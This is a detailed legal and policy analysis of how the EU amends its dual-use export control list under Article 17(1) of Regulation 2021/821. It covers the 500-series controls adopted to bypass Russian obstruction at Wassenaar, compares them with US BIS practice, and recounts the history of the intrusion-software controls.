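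Article 10 gives the compilation some effect in the other member states. Once the Commission has published a Dutch entry, for example, the Italian authority can rely on it to demand a licence from an Italian exporter. But the entry binds the exporter only after the authority has informed the company that the items may be intended for a use that threatens public security or human rights. Annex I is the only list that automatically binds exporters throughout the EU.

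### Article 17(1), phrase by phrase

In Article 17(1), the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union kept control of the main rules and let the Commission update the list. The link between the informal groups and EU law depends mostly on the wording of that provision.

The Commission "is empowered to adopt delegated acts" to amend the annex. These are binding measures that the Commission adopts under a power given by a legislative act, and Parliament or the Council can object to them. The EU's treaties allow such acts only for the non-essential parts of a law and require the legislators to define how far the power extends.

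Annex I "shall be amended in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" described in the article. The word "shall" could mean that the Commission has to update the list, or only that any update has to match what the regimes agreed. The second reading fits better with the word "empowered" and the lack of a deadline, but in practice the Commission treats updating as a duty. Under either reading, it has little choice about what to add or delete.

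Lawyers usually keep "obligations" for what a state is legally bound to do, and the article provides for those separately when it mentions the "ratification of relevant international treaties", such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. "Commitments" is broad enough to cover political promises. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation of 20.10.2021* (2021), the first update under the new regulation, makes the lists of the Australia Group and the missile regime binding on every exporter in the EU, though its footnotes describe the former as an "informal forum" and the latter as an "informal political understanding".

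The article also covers "any amendment thereof", meaning later changes to the commitments. Parliament and Council therefore agreed in 2021 to a procedure for following future lists.

The commitments must be ones "that Member States and, where applicable, the Union have accepted". The equivalent wording in the older regulation, as quoted in the European Commission's 2020 update, mentioned only member states. The EU is a member of the Australia Group and an observer in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It belongs to neither Wassenaar nor the missile regime, so only its member states have made commitments in those two regimes.

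Not every member state belongs to every group. Cyprus is outside Wassenaar, and nine EU countries are outside the missile regime. The article cannot require all 27 to have joined a group, because Cyprus's absence would then keep every Wassenaar entry out of Annex I. A company in Cyprus therefore has to obey Wassenaar controls that its government had no vote on.

Finally, states must have accepted the commitments "as members of the international non-proliferation regimes and export control arrangements". The regulation defines 22 terms, but it does not define these regimes or arrangements. Annex I begins by naming the four groups and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it introduces them with the word "including", so the list of sources may not be exhaustive.

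Together, these phrases give a political commitment a legal role within the EU that it does not have between states. If the members have agreed to control an item, the Commission can add it to Annex I, which binds companies as firmly as the rest of the regulation. Article 17(1) gives the Commission no power to list an item on which nobody has accepted a commitment, however dangerous the item may be. BIS can add items to the American list without such a commitment.

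The legislators chose a looser rule for Annex II, which contains the EU's standing licences for less risky exports. Under Article 17(2), the Commission acts "taking into consideration" the regimes' commitments and "relevant geopolitical developments". It used that power in May 2022 to remove Russia from the standing licences, although no regime had asked it to.

### The yearly update

The cycle begins with the changes the regimes agreed in the previous calendar year. Commission officials draft a new Annex I and consult experts from each member state, mainly in the Dual-Use Coordination Group, which the Commission chairs. The group discussed the 2021 update on 8 June 2021 and the 2025 update on 12 June 2025, according to the Commission's memorandum on the 2025 update (European Commission, 2025). Many of the member states' governments have already accepted the changes in the regimes, so the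 discussion is largely about getting the text right.

The Commission then adopts the act, usually in September or October, and sends it to Parliament and the Council. They have two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two. An objection from either stops the act, but neither can amend it. Under the EU treaties, the Council needs a qualified majority to object and Parliament needs a majority of all its members. A single government therefore cannot block an entry's adoption in Brussels, although it can block the entry at Wassenaar.

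If neither institution objects, the Commission publishes the act in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, and it enters into force the next day. The Commission says the quick entry into force is needed to comply with international security commitments as soon as possible.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), dated 24 July, reviews how the Commission had used its power up to December 2025. Its text mentions seven delegated acts that kept the control list up to date and, "additionally", one on Russia, but it then lists only seven acts in total, including the one on Russia. The Commission had therefore updated the control list six times by December 2025, and the November 2026 update is the seventh.

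| Delegated regulation | Main regime changes covered | Adopted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022/1 | 2020 | 20 October 2021 | 6 January 2022 |
| 2023/66 | 2021 | 21 October 2022 | 11 January 2023 |
| 2023/996 | Australia Group, 2022 | 23 February 2023 | 25 May 2023 |
| 2023/2616 | February to December 2022 | 15 September 2023 | 15 December 2023 |
| 2024/2547 | June to December 2023 | 5 September 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
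| 2025/2003 | 2024 | 8 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 |
| 2026/2288 | 2025 | Announced 14 September 2026 | 19 November 2026 |

The EU published the first six acts 63 to 91 days after their adoption, and neither Parliament nor the Council stopped any of the seven. The Commission departed from the yearly pattern in 2023, when it adopted two acts on the 2022 changes, first for the Australia Group's items and later for the rest.

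The most recent act took effect on 20 November 2026, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the German export-software maker AEB. It follows decisions that Wassenaar, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group made in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Wassenaar held its 2025 plenary in early December, so its changes took almost a year to reach European exporters. Automated peptide synthesizers, controlled under American law since December 2024, were added to Annex I in November 2025, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

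The Commission gives much briefer reasons for an update than BIS does. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) fills 251 pages of the Official Journal because it replaces the whole of Annex I to make the list easier to consult, but it opens with only five short paragraphs of justification. In them, the Commission states that the regimes changed their lists during 2024, that member states had accepted some further commitments, and that Annex I should change accordingly. Article 17(1) requires the Commission to show little more than this.

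Translation can introduce errors into the EU list, a problem the United States doesn't have. Every language version of an EU regulation is equally authentic, so a translation error can change what a company may export. In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a separate act to correct errors in eight languages. The Swedish text of one entry on chip-making equipment, for example, had specified the wrong type of filter since the 2025 update.

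### How the Commission's power was renewed

Parliament and Council gave the Commission its power for five years from 9 September 2021. Article 18 automatically extends it for another five years unless either institution objects at least three months before the term ends. The deadline for objecting was about 9 June 2026.

The Commission was supposed to inform them first, in a report due nine months before the period ended, by 9 December 2025. That report came on 24 July 2026, more than seven months late and about six weeks after the last date for opposing the extension. In it, the Commission still concludes that there is a "clear need" for the extension and invites the two institutions to take note.

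The delay probably made no legal difference, because Article 18 extends the power unless Parliament or the Council objects, regardless of the report. The report mentions no opposition. The Commission announced the 2026 update five days into the new period, and Parliament and the Council let it become law. The power therefore appears to have been renewed automatically until September 2031. Either institution can still revoke it at any time, although acts already in force would remain valid.

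Still, this is a weak check. The Commission is supposed to account for its use of the power before the other institutions decide whether to let it continue, but this time they had only its published acts to judge by. The record consisted of six routine updates and one act on Russia, so they may not have felt they needed more information.

A wider review has also begun. The regulation requires the Commission to evaluate the whole system between September 2026 and September 2028 and report its findings to Parliament, the Council and the European Economic and Social Committee. The Commission's *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* ran from 23 July to 15 October 2026. The evaluation covers how well the regulation protects security and human rights and what it costs businesses. It cannot change Article 17(1), which only Parliament and the Council can amend.

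### The reaction vessel in Europe

The chemical reaction vessel has the same number, 2B350, and the same limits in Annex I as in the American list. The minimum volume appears as 0,1 m³ because the EU's style rules require a decimal comma even in English. Annex I also turns some of the regimes' advice to governments into advice to everyone. For example, the Australia Group's note on components inside larger machines sets out what governments "should weigh", while a general note in Annex I on the same question reads "it is necessary to weigh".

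Suppose a company near Milan receives the same two orders as the one in Ohio, from drug manufacturers in India and Brazil who want 2,000-litre glass-lined reactors. The American company needed a licence only for Brazil, but the Italian company needs an authorisation for both sales. Article 3 applies to every destination outside the EU, and the EU has no country chart that exempts fellow members of a regime.

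The broadest standing licence in Annex II covers exports of most Annex I items to a short list of close partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, so the company could send the reactor to Osaka without an individual application if it met the conditions. India and Brazil are not on that list. To sell to either, the company has to apply to the Italian authority and supply a statement of what the buyer will use the reactor for, unless Italy has issued a general licence of its own that covers the sale. If the reactor is in a warehouse in Austria, the Italian authority must also consult the Austrian one, which normally has ten working days to object and whose objection would bind Italy.

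| 2,000-litre glass-lined reactor | To India | To Brazil | To Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the United States | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| From the EU | Authorisation | Authorisation | Standing licence |

A sale to a factory in Lyon would need no authorisation, since the reactor would stay inside the EU. The invoice or contract would only have to mention that the reactor is subject to controls if it leaves the EU. Annex IV is a short list of especially sensitive items that need a licence even between member states, but reaction vessels are not on it.

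The digit after the letter usually means the same as in the American list, so the 3 in 2B350 marks an item from the Australia Group. In Category 0, however, items from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list have a 0 after the letter, as Wassenaar items do elsewhere. Annex I also uses a 4 for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Annex I has no equivalent of the American 9, but it does have a "500 series" of entries for items that the regimes have not agreed to control, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains in *EU updates dual-use control list*. The first of these entries appeared in the 2025 update.

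## Binding controls adopted without full consensus

Before the 500 series existed, an EU government that wanted to control a technology blocked at Wassenaar had to do so alone. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) records that three governments adopted national lists within a month in 2023. Spain published controls on quantum computing, additive manufacturing and other emerging technologies on 31 May. The Netherlands adopted its controls on chip-making equipment on 23 June, after discussions with international partners. Lithuania's list, adopted on 28 June, had a different purpose. It banned exports under a range of customs codes, including aircraft engines, machinery and measuring devices, to limit foreign states' ability to wage war on Ukraine. Finland opened a consultation on a draft list that November.

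### The trouble with separate lists

The Commission published the White Paper, a policy document meant to start a discussion, on 24 January 2024. The Commission feared a "patchwork" of controls with gaps that buyers could exploit. A national list covers exports from the EU but not sales within it, so a Spanish company that cannot ship a product to a buyer outside the EU can still sell it to a customer in another member state. If that state has no similar control, the customer can then legally export it. The Commission calls this forum shopping and points out that it also disadvantages companies in states that do impose controls.

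Other governments can adopt a control from the published compilation of national lists, but the Commission doubted that this would close the gap. Some states' own laws gave them no power to do so. Most of those using the compilation, or planning to, intended to notify exporters one at a time, which is slow and can miss companies unknown to the authority. A government must tell the others when it refuses an export on the basis of another state's list, but it doesn't have to report approvals or say that it applies no control. The Dutch government therefore could not know how many other states were applying its controls on chip-making equipment.

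Member states did not have to consult each other before adopting a national control, but if another country challenged one at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend it on behalf of the whole EU. Such a challenge was realistic, since China had begun a dispute there over American chip controls in December 2022.

A single state is also easier to pressure. The usual example is the Netherlands, home of ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines for printing circuits on chips. In October 2023, after the Dutch had cooperated with Washington on restricting sales to China, the United States extended its own controls to two older generations of machines that only ASML makes, according to a European Parliament research service briefing summarised in WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

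### Two ways into Annex I

The Commission wanted to add the blocked items to Annex I, so that the controls would bind exporters in all 27 member states on the same day. It wanted to add only items that member states had supported within the regimes and that certain regime members, "in particular Russia", had blocked.

The Commission's White Paper set out two ways of doing this. The Commission could propose ordinary legislation, which Parliament and the Council would have to adopt jointly, or it could use a delegated act, which takes effect unless one of them objects. But it could use a delegated act only if the new entries reflected international commitments that the member states had made. The Commission said it could consider this option if governments were later "in a position to confirm" such commitments. In January 2024 it still lacked that confirmation, which only the governments could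 give.

Member governments had some reason to prefer the delegated-act route to a new EU power over export controls. Bora and Rueda (2025) name resistance from larger member states as a major obstacle to a common policy. Under the delegated-act route, nothing would enter Annex I until the governments had accepted it, and they would keep issuing licences.

The Commission also proposed a senior forum for political coordination, better coordination of national lists and an early evaluation of the whole regulation. In its *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), the Commission says it has been moving forward on all three. In April 2025 it recommended a procedure for coordinating national lists, according to the presentation *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. The Commission had wanted to bring the evaluation forward to early 2025, but it began only in 2026.

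### From commitment to law in 2025

On 23 May 2025, sixteen months after the White Paper, the governments gave the European Commission the missing confirmation that they had "all accepted, also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, further commitments" to control additional items. The quotation comes from the third recital, or introductory paragraph, of the delegated regulation that the Commission adopted that September.

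The Commission sent the relevant documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June, thirteen days after hearing from the governments. It had presumably done much of the drafting before it heard from them. The usual consultation and two-month scrutiny followed, and from 15 November 2025 companies anywhere in the EU needed authorisation to export the new items.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 January 2024 | Commission proposes adding blocked items to Annex I |
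| 23 May 2025 | Member states report their further commitments |
| 8 September 2025 | Commission adopts Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 |
| 8 November 2025 | Parliament's deadline for objecting |
| 15 November 2025 | The new entries become binding |

The same act also copied the changes that the regimes had agreed during 2024. The Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for how few there were. Exporters can trace these changes to public documents. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) names several, including Wassenaar's list of 5 December 2024. The additional items are not on that list because Wassenaar had not adopted them.

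### The 500 series

The additional items have a 5 where an ordinary Wassenaar entry has a 0. Quantum computers, for example, are entry 4A506. An exporter can see from the 5 that the control did not come from a list agreed by the whole regime, but the legal effect is the same.

The 2025 update covered far more of the quantum industry than the computers themselves. According to the University of Liège, the additions included components designed to work at very low temperatures, the cooling systems that produce those temperatures, amplifiers for weak signals and equipment for testing chips at low temperatures. For chip-making, they included machines that deposit material one atomic layer at a time, lithography and etching equipment, and the masks that carry a circuit's pattern. The update also added certain advanced chips, heat-resistant coatings and metal 3D printers. The peptide synthesizers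 in the same update came from the Australia Group through its usual process.

The law firm Pillsbury calls the series "EU-only controls" in *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The label fits the numbering, but other countries control many of the same items. Pillsbury reports that the United Kingdom was about to adopt similar entries, and Crowell & Moring's *European Commission revises dual use list* (2025) notes that the United States had already implemented many of the changes.

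The Commission used the same method again a year later. The Brussels Times reported that Delegated Regulation 2026/2288, in force since 20 November 2026, reflects further commitments by member states as well as the regimes' 2025 decisions. AEB lists the additions to two entries in the 500 series. Entry 3B501, on chip-making equipment, now also covers machines for depositing molybdenum and ruthenium, equipment for extreme ultraviolet lithography and its masks, and machines that clean wafers one at a time. Entry 3A501, on electronic components, now also covers semiconductor power switches, more types of integrated circuit, and a type of rotary encoder, a sensor that measures a shaft's angle.

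Some of these changes seem to have begun as national controls. According to Global Sanctions, the compilation of national lists in July 2026 still included Finnish controls on high-performance chips such as graphics processors, the kind used to train AI systems. The November update added chips with one or more digital processing units to Annex I, which suggests considerable overlap with the Finnish controls. Spain's list covered 3D printers for energetic materials, such as explosives and propellants, and the update also added equipment of that kind.

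Governments still make their own lists, however. Papers registered in the Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026) show that Flanders was planning a further national control in early 2026. They also show that a Council working party was scheduled to discuss the common update in January and April, months before the Commission adopted it. The Council restricted access to the revised draft of 16 April.

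### Does Article 17(1) allow this?

Article 17(1) ties changes in Annex I to commitments that member states have accepted "as members of" the regimes. Before the 500 series, the regimes' members had accepted every entry together. Wassenaar had not adopted the 500 series entries as a group, so the Commission had to treat a commitment by some Wassenaar members as enough.

The published legal reasoning is very short. In the explanatory memorandum to the final text, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), the European Commission quotes Article 17(1) and refers to its power to amend the annexes. It adds that this power covers certain commitments that states have made as Wassenaar members but that "have not yet been added" to the group's list.

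The article's wording gives this reading some support, since it refers to what states have accepted and does not mention a regime's list or a plenary decision. The reading also fits Wassenaar, whose commitments are promises by individual governments. A plenary decision is the usual evidence of such a promise, but a clear statement from the governments could also serve. If the Commission kept to the plan in its White Paper, member states had already supported these items within the regimes, so they had at least acted as regime members.

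The main difficulty is that "as members" must limit the Commission's power. In ordinary usage, a state that accepts a commitment as a member of a group agrees to something the group has agreed, and Wassenaar had not agreed to these entries. If a message from the EU's governments is enough, they could presumably use the same method for an item that nobody had ever proposed at Wassenaar. Parliament and the Council gave the Commission a power to copy commitments made elsewhere, but on this reading it comes close to a power to list whatever the governments unanimously want, without the vote in Parliament that ordinary legislation requires. The EU treaties require legislators to define the scope of a delegated power, which is a reason to be wary of a reading that removes one of the power's main limits.

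The Commission's own White Paper can be used against it. In January 2024 the Commission wrote that the EU could not adopt uniform controls "independently from what is adopted in the multilateral regimes", except in very limited areas such as cyber-surveillance. It also asked whether the EU needed a new legal provision for this purpose, and the EU had not added one by September 2025. The Commission could reply that it had not reversed its position, because the same paper described the delegated act as a possible route. The change was that the governments now said they had made the commitments.

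It is also unclear to whom the governments made these promises. In the memorandum, the Commission does not identify the other parties or the document containing the promises. If the governments told their fellow Wassenaar members that they would apply the blocked entries, they could reasonably claim to have acted as members of the group. If they promised only each other, the arrangement looks more like an internal EU agreement that has little to do with Wassenaar.

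Cyprus makes this problem clearer. The Commission wrote that "all" the member states had accepted the commitments, but it had noted in the White Paper that Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, so Cyprus cannot have accepted them as a member. The word "also" may be there to allow for this, with all 27 governments accepting the commitments as EU states and 26 of them doing so as Wassenaar members too. The European Commission's *Report on the delegation of power to adopt delegated acts* (2026) omits the word and describes the commitments simply as ones that member states undertook "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Cyprus's absence does not defeat the argument by itself, since Annex I has long included Wassenaar entries that Cyprus had no part in agreeing, but the group had made a decision in those cases.

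The Commission's reading is possible but much less secure than the basis for an ordinary update. It is easiest to defend for an entry that Wassenaar's experts had worked on and most members had supported. If the group had never considered the item, the phrase "as members" would have almost no meaning.

### What Parliament and the Council did

Either institution could have stopped the act, but neither did. Parliament had until 8 November 2025 to object. During the scrutiny period, the law firm CMS advised companies that objections were rare and that they should start preparing for the new list.

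The Council's silence is not surprising, because it consists of the same governments that had accepted the commitments in May. Parliament had more reason to object, since it had no part in making the commitments and legislation would have let it amend and vote on the text. According to WorldECR, the briefing from Parliament's research service also told members that many experts saw the EU as "consolidating powers in export controls" to overcome Russian obstruction. At least one member, the Dutch MEP Bart Groothuis, welcomed the step. He told a Dutch newspaper that it was vital for the economic security of European companies, according to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*.

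The two institutions have since raised no objection to the 2026 act either, and have allowed the Commission's delegated power to continue for another five years. This makes a political challenge from either of them less likely, but it does not settle the legal question, because their failure to object cannot give the Commission a power it lacks under Article 17(1). A company refused a licence for a 500-series item could still argue that the entry was invalid.

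### The American rule of September 2024

The United States had responded to the same deadlock a year earlier. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can list an item without such a commitment. Its rule of 6 September 2024 created entries for quantum computers and related components, certain chip-making equipment, technology for an advanced type of transistor, and 3D printers for metal. The rule took effect on publication, and BIS invited comments afterwards.

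The American entry for quantum computers is 4A906, and the EU's is 4A506. The entry BIS published starts at 34 working qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. A machine with 34 to 99 qubits is covered only if it makes at most one error in 10,000 operations of a standard type. The permitted error rate rises with the number of qubits, and from 2,000 qubits upwards there is no error limit.

BIS required a licence to export the new items to every destination, including close allies. It then created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls for countries that had adopted equivalent controls. BIS publishes a table on its website showing which countries qualify for which items. An American company can ship an item to a country listed for it without applying for a licence if it meets the exception's other conditions. A country that controls quantum computers but not metal printers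 could therefore qualify only for quantum computers.

A company exporting to a country outside the table has to apply for a licence. BIS said it would generally approve applications for close partners and refuse them for countries such as China and Russia. Since allies could usually get the equipment with a licence anyway, the exception mainly spares their companies the delay and uncertainty of applying. That can matter a good deal to a laboratory waiting for a cooling system.

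The American exception reverses the usual Wassenaar sequence, in which governments agree on an entry and then copy it into their own law. Each government first adopts the control in its own law, and BIS then decides whether it is equivalent. Wassenaar membership is not required, so Cyprus could in principle qualify through Annex I, but a member that has not adopted the control could not.

### What holds each arrangement together

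A government that regrets accepting a 500-series entry cannot stop applying it on its own. The entry is part of an EU regulation, so exporters must comply until the EU changes Annex I or a court annuls the entry. The state's licensing authority can still approve individual sales, and may do so generously.

The United States' partners are less tightly bound, because no rule requires them to keep their controls. They adopt equivalent controls partly because they share the concern about the technology and partly because their companies then get easier access to American products. If a partner repealed its control, BIS could remove that country from the table of eligible countries, and its companies would have to wait for licences again. BIS could also remove a partner, or change what counts as equivalent, without that partner's consent.

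| | Wassenaar entry | EU 500 series | American exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | All 42 members | All 27 EU governments, in practice | BIS and each partner separately |
| What keeps states in | Political commitment | EU law | Shared concern and licence-free trade |
| Who can block it | Any member | Any EU government, probably | Nobody, but partners can decline |
| What it fails to cover | Items that one member vetoes | Suppliers outside the EU | Partners' own products, unless they legislate |

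Under the EU's method, Russia can no longer veto additions to the common list, but any of the 27 member states may be able to. Article 17(1) does not clearly require every member state to accept a commitment, but the Commission stressed that all of them had, and its case would be weaker if one government refused. The common list may therefore omit items that matter greatly to one country's industry, or control them more narrowly. This is one reason national lists are likely to survive alongside the 500 series.

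The American rule can cover a new technology faster because no other government has to agree to it. It also applies to American products after they leave the country, since the EAR cover reexports. But it cannot require a Japanese or German manufacturer to obtain a licence for a machine outside American jurisdiction. The Japanese government or the EU has to impose that requirement, and if one of them declines, its suppliers can make the sale instead of an American company.

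Both arrangements cover fewer states than Wassenaar would have. All 42 Wassenaar members are expected to control an item on its lists, including those outside both the EU and the American table. A Wassenaar entry also gives non-member countries that follow the lists one public text to copy. Without it, they have to choose between the European and American versions, which can diverge with each update.

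The two arrangements can also reinforce each other. Before November 2025, an EU state needed a national list to have controls like the American ones. Annex I now imposes many of those controls in all 27 states, including those that never adopted a national list. BIS still decides item by item whether to add each of those states to its table.

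## Delay, divergence and refusal after a list is agreed

Wassenaar sets no deadline for its members to write agreed changes into their own law. It expects them to do so "as soon as possible", as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) put it in its rule adopting the December 2014 changes. The United States has taken from five months to more than eight years.

### From plenary to law

The table compares the month Wassenaar's members agreed a set of changes with the date of the main measure adopting them. The lag is counted in calendar months, so it can be off by a few weeks. Wassenaar held no plenary in 2020, so the table has no row for that year.

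| Changes agreed | Adopted by | Main measure | Lag in months | Parts adopted separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | United States | 21 May 2015 | 5 | – |
| December 2015 | United States | 20 September 2016 | 9 | – |
| December 2016 | United States | August 2017 | 8 | – |
| December 2017 | United States | October 2018 | 10 | Intrusion software, March 2022 |
| December 2018 | United States | September 2020 | 21 | Some emerging technologies, May 2019 |
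| December 2019 | United States | 29 March 2021 | 15 | Some emerging technologies, October 2020 |
| December 2021 | United States | 24 February 2023 | 14 | Four technologies, August 2022 |
| December 2022 | United States | 18 October 2023 | 10 | – |
| December 2024 | EU | 15 November 2025 | 11 | – |
| December 2025 | EU | 20 November 2026 | 11 | – |
| December 2025 | United Kingdom | 1 December 2026 (planned) | 12 | – |

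The EU took eleven months in both 2025 and 2026. Five of the eight American packages took less time than that, and three took longer. The EU's timing is predictable because it works to a yearly cycle, while BIS has no such schedule and can be quicker or much slower.

BIS also moves faster on items it separates from the rest of a package, as it did with four technologies from the 2021 package. Baker McKenzie describes a similar split for the 2019 changes. BIS adopted the emerging technologies first and left the other changes until the following March. Most of those later changes narrowed or clarified existing controls.

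Some causes of delay are visible in the rules. The 2015 changes raised the threshold for computers, so the President had to send Congress a report, which he did on 1 June 2016. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) also used that year's rule to make two changes that Wassenaar had not agreed: it simplified its encryption controls and dropped a review procedure for foreign nationals. The pandemic may account for the last few months of the 21-month wait for the 2018 changes, but not for the 15 months before the pandemic.

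Because many changes loosen controls, a long lag can leave companies under stricter rules than their competitors, rather than free to sell something dangerous. In 2015, for example, Wassenaar's members dropped certain aircraft seals from their control list after testing showed that the seals' fluorine content did not give them the expected resistance to heat and chemicals. American makers waited nine months for the same relief. Even when a change tightens a control, the lag does not show how many sales took place in the meantime, or how strictly the government licensed them afterwards.

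A national rule issued promptly can still differ from the agreed list. In its May 2015 rule, BIS let companies sell certain plasma etching machines, used to make chips, to civil users under a licence exception because it had found equivalent machines in China. The machines stayed on Wassenaar's list until the members removed them that December. BIS also left out a note on lithography equipment by mistake and restored it a year later.

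In the May 2015 rule, BIS also replaced the CoCom members in country group A:1 with Wassenaar's members, 21 years after CoCom dissolved.

### The British statutory instrument

When the United Kingdom left the EU, it kept a copy of the EU's 2009 dual-use regulation. The EU has since replaced the original, but the British dual-use list is still an annex to the copy. Ministers update the list by statutory instrument, which is law they make under powers from an Act of Parliament. Parliament can reject an instrument but normally cannot amend it.

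The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade told exporters about the latest update on 23 October 2026, in *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). Ministers laid the regulations before Parliament on 3 November. The regulations are due to take effect on 1 December, according to the updated notice, which Mr. Sanctions reposted as *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

The regulations copy the changes from the regimes' 2025 reviews. They also update controls on chip-making equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. The department attributes these updates to the country's "wider international commitments". British exporters therefore find both kinds of control in one instrument, much as EU exporters do.

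Northern Ireland still follows the EU's dual-use rules, so a company in Belfast presumably had to comply with the new EU list from 20 November, while one in Glasgow had until 1 December to prepare for the British version.

### The intrusion-software entry

The table dates each package by its main rule, so it does not show entries that BIS held back. The longest delay was for a group of entries that Wassenaar's members agreed on in December 2013. BIS left them out when it adopted that year's other changes, and American exporters did not have to follow them until March 2022.

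The entries dealt with hacking and surveillance tools. Kevin Wolf, then the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said at a congressional hearing in January 2016 that another member had proposed them in 2012 (the hearing is transcribed in the House Oversight Committee's *Wassenaar*, 2016). The aim was to keep the products of companies such as Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma in Germany and Vupen in France away from governments that would use them against their own citizens.

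Members defined "intrusion software" as software designed to enter a computer or phone covertly and then extract or change data, or make the device run someone else's instructions. They controlled the equipment and software for creating, delivering or directing it, and the technology for developing it. They left intrusion software itself uncontrolled because people might unknowingly carry it on their phones. A separate entry covered systems for monitoring internet traffic.

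The control on development technology caused much of the trouble. To repair a flaw, security engineers often need to see an exploit, which is code that shows how an attacker could use the flaw, but the same information can help someone develop intrusion software. The entry also lacked measurable limits like those for the chemical reaction vessel. Exporters had to decide what a program was designed to do, though an attacker or a company testing its own defences could use the same code.

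Representative Jim Langevin reminded the witnesses that Wassenaar has criteria for choosing dual-use items. Members should consider whether suppliers outside the group already sell the item, whether governments can control its export effectively, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively. Vann Van Diepen of the State Department replied that these were factors to weigh, not a checklist. He pointed out that the Australia Group controls pathogens that people can dig up in their own backyards, and that the United States still found those controls worthwhile.

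The EU adopted the entries in October 2014, according to Export Law Blog's *BIS Finally Releases Proposed Cybersecurity Rules* (2015), and they took effect at the end of that year. BIS missed the September 2014 date it had announced for its own proposal. Wolf told the hearing that his staff became worried while drafting the rule because the control on technology seemed far broader than they had understood when they agreed to it.

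### The proposal of May 2015 and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore published the entries as a proposal and asked for comments, which Wolf called unprecedented for a Wassenaar entry. In its *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), the agency explains that the rule was exempt from the usual comment procedure because it concerned military and foreign affairs. BIS asked for comments anyway because it did not know how the rule would affect companies.

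Under the proposal, companies would need a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would by default refuse licences for products that had or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws still unknown to the software's maker. BIS also asked companies how many extra licences they would need and whether the rule would hamper legitimate research on security flaws.

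Almost 300 comments arrived. Many commenters argued that the entries covered more than their drafters had intended, that the licensing burden would fall on legitimate work, and that the technology control could cripple security research. At the hearing, a vice president of the security company Symantec estimated that the company would need at least 1,000 new licences, up from fewer than a dozen at the time. Preparing each application took six months on average.

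Iain Mulholland of the software company VMware described one repair. A researcher in Poland had found a flaw, his parent company was in the Netherlands, VMware's response team was in the United States and Canada, and the engineers who wrote the patch were in India. Mulholland counted a separate licence for nearly every step, and several more for conversations inside the American office, where sharing the exploit with a foreign colleague would be a deemed export.

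These witnesses were estimating the cost of a rule they opposed, and not every detail was accurate. Mulholland included a licence for shipping from Poland to the Netherlands, but EU law requires none for most transfers between member states. Still, the officials conceded the main point. Van Diepen said the proposal had "missed the mark", and his colleague Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation at Wassenaar, said the government had not meant to cover many of the situations companies described.

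The warning came late because the earlier consultation had failed. Commerce had shown the original idea to a technical advisory committee of industry volunteers, who raised no objection. Symantec's witness said that no security company she knew of sat on those committees at the time, and that the members had seen different wording from the text Wassenaar adopted.

### Back to Wassenaar

The administration could have kept the Wassenaar text and written a less restrictive American rule. The entries were on the least sensitive part of the list, which left BIS wide discretion over licensing. Van Diepen told Congress that if the government found a satisfactory way to implement them, "no one else can gainsay us".

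Companies answered that a better American rule would not help them receive information from researchers in countries that had adopted the broad text. Langevin argued that any reading of the plain language would cover important security products, in a statement reported in Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control*.

On 1 March 2016, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told thirteen industry groups that the United States had proposed removing the control on development technology (Wiggin and Dana, *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*). Removal required the consent of all 41 members, many of which had already applied the entry and reported no difficulty. The effort continued under the next president, and BSA (2017), a software industry association, welcomed a bipartisan letter urging the new administration to persist.

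In December 2017 the members kept the technology control, which the United States had wanted deleted, but exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the entries on equipment and software to tools for "command and control", and exempted products that only provide basic software updates.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took almost four more years to adopt the revised text. Its *Information Security Controls* (2021), published that October, combined that text with a new licence exception covering most destinations. The exception excludes most government buyers in countries of concern and restricts sales to private buyers in a smaller group of countries. It also does not apply if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the item will help someone interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission.

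BIS counted 980 shipments in 2020 under the existing classifications that the rule amended, and expected 120 of them to need a licence application under the new terms. This is much narrower than requiring a licence for every destination except Canada.

BIS postponed the start date from 19 January 2022 to 7 March to give companies more time, according to Crowell & Moring's *Close of Comments on Commerce Cyber Rule* (2022). In May, BIS adjusted the exception again after further comments, according to KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022).

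### Why Brussels copied and Washington stopped

The EU had only recently become quick enough to adopt the entry first. Privacy International, a campaign group, complained in *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* (2013) that changes the regimes made during 2010 reached the EU list only in April 2012. At the time, Parliament and the Council had to legislate for each update. In 2014 they gave the Commission power to update the list by delegated act, and the first batch of updates included the intrusion entries.

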